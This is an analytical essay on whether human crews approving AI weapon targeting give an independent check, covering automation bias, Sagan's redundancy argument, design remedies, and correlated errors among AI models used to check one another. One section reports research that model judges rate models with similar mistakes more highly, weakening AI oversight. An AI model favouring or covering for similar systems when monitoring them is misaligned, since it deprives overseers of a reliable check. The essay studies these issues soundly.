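
When many batteries can see the same plane, independent judgement can increase the danger to it. If ten crews each have a 25% chance of approving the shot and decide independently, the chance that at least one fires is 94%, compared with 25% if all ten always reached the same verdict. Independence makes it unlikely that all ten will fire, but one missile may be enough to destroy the plane.

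### Two people at one screen

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had not announced, and as likely to follow its wrong directives.

Skitka's report to NASA gives more detail on what is evidently the same experiment. Forty-eight students flew a simulated aircraft alone, and 96 flew in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives. Neither figure differed significantly between students flying alone and those flying in pairs.

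If two people had noticed problems independently, and either could have prevented an error, pairs should have made roughly 1.4 fewer errors of each kind than students working alone. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected that difference, but it could have missed a small benefit from the second person.

The result doesn't show that the aid deceived both members of a pair. The co-pilots were also working through 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. A co-pilot might not have looked, might have looked and agreed with the aid, or might have noticed the error and kept quiet. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots, but it didn't test pilots working alone for comparison.

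Crews at separate batteries can't distract one another or leave the checking to someone at the same screen, so they may do better than these pairs. But they can still make the same mistake. When a cue deceives nearly everybody, as the false fire message did in the simulator study that Aviation Today described, crews will show little disagreement that could reveal the error.

### What crews share besides the software

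People who decide separately still tend to use similar information and to process it in similar ways, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out, and social influence can make their errors still more alike. Crews in one fleet share much more than most groups do:

- Training teaches them what to doubt and how quickly to act. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system.
- Rules of engagement tell them when they may fire. A new order can change every crew's behaviour overnight.
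- Displays determine which evidence they can see. If a screen shows only a symbol, every crew lacks the same details.
- Data feeds supply the evidence itself. An outdated entry in a shared database can mislead crews who ignore the software's recommendation.

Some of these factors mainly raise the average rate at which crews approve wrong nominations. If training makes every crew approve 60% of them in every incident, it does harm but adds no spread. A factor adds spread when its effect changes from one incident to the next. Displays and data feeds can do this because they may expose one fault to every crew and hide another from all of them.

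*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines whether people who share training or a team tend to be wrong together. It uses records from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. The project's organisers assigned training at random. After allowing for question difficulty and each person's accuracy, forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. For groups of three, the figure was 1.21.

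This suggests that a shared source of information may be more dangerous than a shared method. The increase from pairs to threes was also much smaller than in the invented fleet. But people may not have joined teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have caused the extra shared errors. Training people to forecast is very different from drilling a crew to fire quickly when a symbol appears, so the result doesn't rule out military training as a cause of shared errors.

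### Whether shared AI advice makes people's errors alike

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how AI affects shared errors. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The first experiment randomly gave them AI help during training, during diagnosis, at both stages or at neither. The researchers measured how often people in the same group made the same mistakes.

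Help during training made the novices more accurate, even when they later worked without AI. But it was associated with more shared errors than help during diagnosis was. People can apparently learn a common way of reading scans from a program and keep using it without the program. Crews who learn from the same software might likewise keep agreeing with one another when they can't see its label.

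In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier cases did better and made fewer shared errors on later cases, which they handled without AI. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that AI leads people to make the same mistakes. The evidence also comes from beginners, who have more to learn from a program than an experienced crew does.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the errors of military classifiers are similarly correlated, buying software from several contractors may give a fleet less variety than expected.

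Spiro then examined whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus had begun to share the models' errors. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining influence of AI was not statistically significant.

This counts against the idea that people's errors converge as soon as AI becomes available. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. The crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had good reason to ignore them. A radar crew with less evidence than its software has much less reason to ignore it.

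### Sagan on redundancy

Political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the 11 September 2001 attacks could make the sites less secure. His argument applies to many systems that rely on backups, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts from it.

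An additional component can cause a common-mode failure. Sagan's example is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the rest of the aircraft. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate used here for simple arithmetic, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of flights. A second engine would cut this to 8.2%, but a third would raise it to 11.5%, because the added risk of fire would outweigh the benefit of another spare.

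An extra battery adds another crew who might notice a mistake, but also another launcher that can shoot down a friendly plane. Extra crews therefore protect against wrongful shots only if they can stop one another from firing.

Sagan also expects people to make less effort when they know that others are on watch. This is social loafing, which he calls "social shirking". Mechanical backups don't have this problem because they are unaware of one another. In a fleet, a crew may rely on headquarters to notice a mistake while headquarters relies on the crew.

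Like UNIDIR, Sagan warns that a backup can encourage people to take greater risks. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might prevent a rubber seal from closing in time. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold weakened both seals.

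How much this matters is an empirical question. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's result for shirking depends on an assumed number. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each addition instead leaves the guards 85% as effective as before, the force never collapses. If it leaves them 95% as effective, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100%.

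Bunn also argues that larger forces have advantages that Sagan leaves out, such as having enough people to require two guards for any critical task. No public data showed which assumption was right, so he proposed testing them with mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's argument. In the simulation, shared failures made security worse as the force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overconfidence alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that the mechanisms Sagan describes can make security worse, but not that they do so in practice.

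The same uncertainty applies to weapons crews. Skitka's results for pairs are some evidence that a second person can add very little, but they are no basis for predicting how a hundred separate crews would behave.

### Information that only one crew has

The best reply to these worries is that crews have information that no shared model has. A crew may have seen the transport plane take off, or heard from a nearby airfield that it was due. Scharre makes a related point about weapons that home in on enemy radars. Someone who launches a missile at a particular radar can consider whether the radar is in a city, but someone who launches the Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

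Ghanem offers another reason to expect human reviewers to differ from machines. He accepts that people share textbooks, habits and mistakes, but argues that a reviewer needs to differ from the machine, not from other people. He cites evidence that altered images which reliably fool classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. How similar crews are to one another matters mainly if they often err where the software does, because their similarity then determines whether a few of them fail or nearly all.

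Local information can greatly reduce the risk of a mass failure even if most crews lack it. Suppose 40% of the crews in the invented fleet have a local source that identifies the transport plane, and those crews approve 10% of wrong nominations at any alert level. The average number of wrongful shots falls from 60 to 40. The chance that none of ten crews objects falls proportionally much more, from 17% to about 0.2%.

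But if crews on high alert don't stop to check their local source, the average falls only to 56, and the chance that none of ten crews objects remains 17%. The local information is then useless on the days when mass failure is most likely.

Local information makes a crew an independent check only if it bears on the particular mistake and comes from a source that the fault has not affected. The crew also has to see it in time and have the authority to act on it. Querying the Tornado's broken IFF from a second battery, for example, would have added no information. The captain of the Sides had a sound source of his own but trusted the Vincennes's source more.

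How clearly a crew sees the conflicting evidence may also matter. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges indicated that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time the experimenters told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average the students showed no bias towards the computer and usually followed the more reliable source, though some tended to favour the computer and others the gauges.

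That is encouraging for fleets that can show crews their local evidence as prominently as the software's label. But the students were answering written questions that already described the conflict. In Skitka's simulated flights, students had to notice the conflict themselves, and they followed the aid more often than not.

### A deferring fleet and an autonomous one

If the software in the invented fleet could fire without consent, one fault would produce 100 wrongful shots. Crews who judge for themselves prevent 75 of these. Crews who defer to the software prevent 40 on average, but only about ten on high alert. Deference therefore removes nearly half of the protection crews could give against the first shots, and most of it on high alert.

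Crews can also limit how many times an error is repeated. Scharre notes that a malfunctioning Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A fully autonomous drone with the same sensor and software but several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them. Suppose each of the 100 batteries has four missiles and meets a new friendly plane every few minutes. An autonomous fleet that nobody could stop would fire on 400 planes. Deferring crews who heard nothing about the error would fire on about 240. If news of the first round reached them in time, they would stop after firing on about 60.

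However, people can stop a fleet without approving every shot. If supervisors could switch off an automatic fleet after the first round, it would fire on 100 planes. The deferring crews save only 40 planes compared with that fleet. The other 300 of the apparent 340 are saved by communications and a working off switch.

When crews must consent before firing, they sometimes refuse to fire at real missiles. In the earlier example, crews who saw the label wrongly rejected 2% of correct labels, which would let through two missiles in an attack of 100. If letting a missile through is as bad as shooting down a friendly plane, requiring these crews' consent is worthwhile when the fleet has more than about one shared fault for every 20 such attacks. Crews who judged without seeing the label wrongly rejected nearly 10% of correct labels. Compared with crews who saw the label, they would save another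 35 planes in each fault but let through nearly eight more missiles in each attack. Their independence would justify letting the extra missiles through only if there were at least one fault for every four or five attacks.

These comparisons assume that the software is equally reliable with or without crews. A military that believes it has an effective human check may be willing to field less reliable software, just as the Challenger managers accepted a greater risk because they trusted the second seal. Deferring crews still approve 60% of wrong nominations. If their presence leads the military to accept more than about 1.7 times as many fleet-wide faults, the fleet will fire on more friendly planes than a fully autonomous fleet with better software would.

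## Which measures keep a human check independent

Crews and machines can fail together because the crew defers to the machine, because the case is difficult for both, or because both rely on outdated data. A remedy for deference may do nothing about the other two causes. Most of the trials concern deference, which is the easiest of the three to manipulate in a laboratory.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

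Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking. They analysed the choices of 199 people who picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave the correct answer for three-quarters of the meals. In some conditions people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In others they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

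| Correct choices | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (estimated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People working alone did no worse on the meals the AI got wrong than on the others, so the difficulty of those meals can't explain the drop from 49% to 8%. Delaying the AI's suggestion reversed less than half of that drop.

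The delay also seems to have made people use good advice less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that such designs reduce reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. With an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, the two effects cancelled out. If they stayed the same size for a machine whose labels were right 98% of the time, the delay would prevent about 38 errors in 10,000 labels and cause about 490. The estimate of 490 is uncertain because it depends on a five-point difference that may be chance, but it shows why a commander can't assume that judging first has no drawbacks.

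A newer trial found a clearer benefit. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested trainee teachers on classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. When the advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own judgement first had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer. When it was sound, their odds were 18% lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so recording a judgement first could still make a fully correct answer less likely when the advice is sound.

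In another trial, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not measurably improve doctors' scores. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports how 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who could use it from the start scored 85%, and those who first answered alone scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from the start did significantly better. The AI scored 87% by itself, so the doctors who used it from the start were mostly getting good advice earlier. The trial did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first took about a minute longer on cases that took ten or eleven minutes.

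Transcripts from the same trial suggested that the doctor's answer also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering that answer. Software meant to give a crew a second opinion should therefore produce that opinion before it receives the crew's judgement.

Showing advice only on request is a weaker version of the same idea. In the first experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When advice was optional, they asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy didn't change. They did slightly worse where the AI was right and perhaps better where it was wrong. When they asked for advice, they tended to follow it, presumably because people ask when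 they are unsure and have little basis for rejecting the answer.

The method also does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Judging first is still the most direct protection against deference, if the operator has evidence good enough to support a judgement.

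### Training on failures and planting them

Training can show operators the machine's mistakes before they meet one in service. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more evidence before accepting its diagnoses, though not always enough. This fits the earlier finding that people monitor software better when its reliability varies. The extra checking takes time in battle.

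Warning people about errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings weakened a biased AI's effect on how people classified invented tissue samples. But Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they had heard it could be wrong.

If failure training gives every crew in a fleet the same list of failures, they may all learn to doubt and overlook the same things. The Patriot incidents that continued in unscripted tests after the Army changed its training may reflect this. Training different crews on different failures might reduce the overlap, though it would also make crews less predictable, and nobody appears to have tested it.

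Airport security continues the exposure on the job with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Screeners therefore see weapons much more often than passengers carry them. Supervisors can also measure how often screeners catch the planted weapons. They cannot do this for real weapons because they never learn about most of the ones that screeners miss. For similar reasons, Ghanem recommends planting errors in the AI output that people review, along with regular practice without the machine so that reviewers keep their skills.

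An air-defence version would have to plant wrong labels to test deference rather than general alertness. Planting them would also change how a sensible operator behaves. In the earlier example of 10,000 missile labels, 200 of them wrong, only 16% of the operator's doubts were justified. Adding about 890 wrong labels would raise that share to half, which would give an operator who wanted to be right as often as possible reason to start acting on doubts. But the operator would then also refuse nearly a tenth of the real missiles.

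Planting false tracks in a battery with live launchers would be dangerous, as the F/A-18 shootdown showed. A crew that has learned to expect tests might also dismiss a real attack as another test. Exercises with disconnected launchers avoid both risks, but crews who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

### Explanations and accountability

Explanations did not protect participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment from the AI's mistakes. Participants saw an explanation with every immediate suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, they still answered correctly only 8% of the time. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

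The form of the explanation also matters. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong, every group that saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. Tutors resisted wrong labels better than online workers did when the AI gave no reasoning, but the two groups did about equally badly when it added written reasoning. The fluent argument may have overcome the tutors' greater scepticism.

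A crew would probably gain most from an explanation it could check at a glance. In the Tornado case, a display that listed the missing IFF reply among the software's reasons would have shown the crew that its own query added no new evidence. The crew would still have had no other way to identify the aircraft.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to make users slower to accept a machine's recommendation. "Reflection machines" prompt users to examine their reasons, and "defeaters" present grounds for doubting the recommendation. Neither has been tested. To work, a defeater must draw on information that the recommendation left out, and people must take notice of it. Officials reportedly failed to take notice of the warnings before the Minab strike.

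Reviewers may also need to know that a claim came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The researchers concealed the source in half the cases, so the kind of mistake the AI made may explain part of the difference. The finding is still a reason to worry about reports like the one on the Chinese ship, which looked like an analyst's work.

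Accountability could make operators more willing to check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still rarely withheld judgement.

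Holding operators accountable for overall accuracy can encourage them to approve every label. A commander who wants a check on wrongful shots therefore has to score those separately and accept that operators will refuse to fire on some real missiles. The scoring rule is also part of doctrine, so a bad one will bias every crew in the same direction.

### Separate sensors and data

None of the measures described so far helps a reviewer whose information is wrong in the same way as the machine's. That reviewer needs another source of information. The best evidence for this comes from incidents rather than trials. The Kosovo weapons officer and the captain of the Sides both reached a sound judgement using a separate sensor.

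A second source can also reduce shared difficulty, because a return that confuses a radar may be easy to identify on an infrared camera. But two sensors can fail together in bad weather or under enemy attack, and a second display adds nothing if the same software has already merged and filtered what it shows. A test should include cases in which the first sensor is wrong and measure how often the crew's view of the second sensor exposes the mistake.

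The time needed to check a target against a second source varies widely. A planned strike can usually wait for a new satellite image, and checking a school's website takes very little time. A battery under attack can use a second sensor only if that sensor is already pointing at the target.

### A different AI model as the second check

Another AI model could check the first one's answer in much less time than a person, and it won't defer to that answer if it never receives it. The two models may still make the same mistakes, but how often is an open question. The best evidence comes from language models and software rather than radar classifiers.

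In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. The agents worked from a specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Ron and colleagues accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents using models from several companies, and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

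Many of the joint failures had one cause. Part of the task was to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several agents.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The first figure is inflated by one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting worked well against errors that only one program made, but much less well against errors that many shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

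Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among five programs from one model gave only 24% of the expected gain. Joint failures were more pronounced on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed, where a second check would be most useful.

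Buying the checking model from another company does not make it independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, and also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes of the shared errors.

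Nogueira and colleagues found an exception to this trend, in which stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models than weaker models' failures were. They measured failures in code rather than wrong answers to questions, and many of their models were small or fairly old. Greater capability may therefore not make errors more similar on every task.

The closest test for recent models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At those error rates, a second model would repeat roughly six in ten of the first one's mistakes. This is the same share as for the deferring crews in the invented example, although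 these models never saw one another's answers.

Variety among checkers is valuable, but an independent checker can still be too inaccurate to be useful. Smaller open models made more varied mistakes. Based on the averages that Hossain and colleagues report, one of them would catch somewhat more than half of a leading model's errors, but it would also reject about a third of that model's correct answers, compared with about 3% for another leading model. On that dataset, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. The mixed group did better on a second dataset.

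No trial has compared a second model with a human reviewer on the same military task. A model is faster and can't copy an answer it hasn't received, but a person may have information the model lacks, such as having seen a transport plane take off. If both rely only on the same radar feed, neither can correct the radar's errors.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, understandable displays and training. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no rate at which operators must catch the machine's mistakes.

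Two international texts mention automation bias, and *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes both. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

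The UN wording comes closest to requiring measurement, since a military can hardly detect automation bias without testing for it. But neither provision specifies how to test, what result would be acceptable or whether to repeat the test after a software update. A state could comply with the Declaration by giving a lecture on automation bias, and there is only weak evidence that warnings alone are enough.

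All three texts require more than a person's presence, but none requires measuring whether that person's judgment is independent of the machine's. The directive's testing requirement would be a natural place to add this. Testers could report how often crews approve the machine's errors, how often they approve the same tracks without seeing the machine's label, and how many real threats they refuse to engage. A single pass mark would be hard to justify, because the right balance between wrongful shots and missed missiles differs between an air base under attack and a planned strike on a building.

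### When there is no time to judge

Some engagements are too short for any of this. The remedies differ in how much of their time they take during the engagement itself.

| Measure | Dependence it can reduce | Time needed during an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Deference | Enough for a full unaided judgement |
| Failure training, planted errors, accountability | Deference | Whatever the extra checking takes |
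| Varied drills | Shared doctrine | None |
| Explanations | Deference, if quick to check | Reading time |
| Separate sensor or data | Shared data, some shared difficulty | Seconds if already in view, otherwise minutes to days |
| Different AI model | Faults in one model | Very little |

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide on the Tornado, which might have been enough to make their own judgement first and check a second source. A crew facing a salvo of rockets may have only a few seconds for each one, so there is little reason to expect their consent to reflect an independent judgement.

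The alternative is for a commander to decide beforehand which kinds of object the machine may engage, where, during which hours and how many times. The machine then acts alone within those limits, which Ghanem, writing about cyber defence, calls an "action envelope". Because the commander sets the limits before the machine has labelled anything, there is no label to defer to, and there is time to consult other people and data.

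Limits of this kind can stop some errors. Suppose the batteries in the invented fleet could fire automatically only at objects moving faster than any transport plane can fly. The faulty update would still label 100 transport planes as bombers, but no battery would fire on them. A cap on automatic launches would limit the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. If the whole fleet had to stop for fresh authorisation after ten launches, one fault could destroy at most about ten planes before somebody checked. But the cap could also prevent the fleet from firing during a real attack until somebody authorised more launches.

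The limits can't stop an error that falls inside them. Permission to engage anti-radiation missiles automatically would have covered the Tornado, though the narrower criteria the RAF board wanted might have saved it. The limits also don't help if the machine applies the speed limit to a speed it has measured wrongly. And an enemy who learns the limits can try to stay outside them.

Deciding beforehand also replaces many crews' judgements with one commander's. If the commander forgets a civilian air corridor, every battery's limits will omit it. But other officers can look for such mistakes before anyone fires by reading the limits, and testers can do so by running recorded flights through them, including flights by friendly aircraft with broken transponders.

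Ghanem would let a machine act without approval only if people can reverse the action within a tolerable time. His example is isolating an infected computer, which an administrator can reconnect. Destroying an aircraft is irreversible, so under his rule a machine may not do it without approval, even when there is no time to get approval. A military defending a base against rockets will not accept that rule, and it has little reason to when the target is certainly a rocket. The case for the rule is stronger when the object could be an aircraft with people on board.
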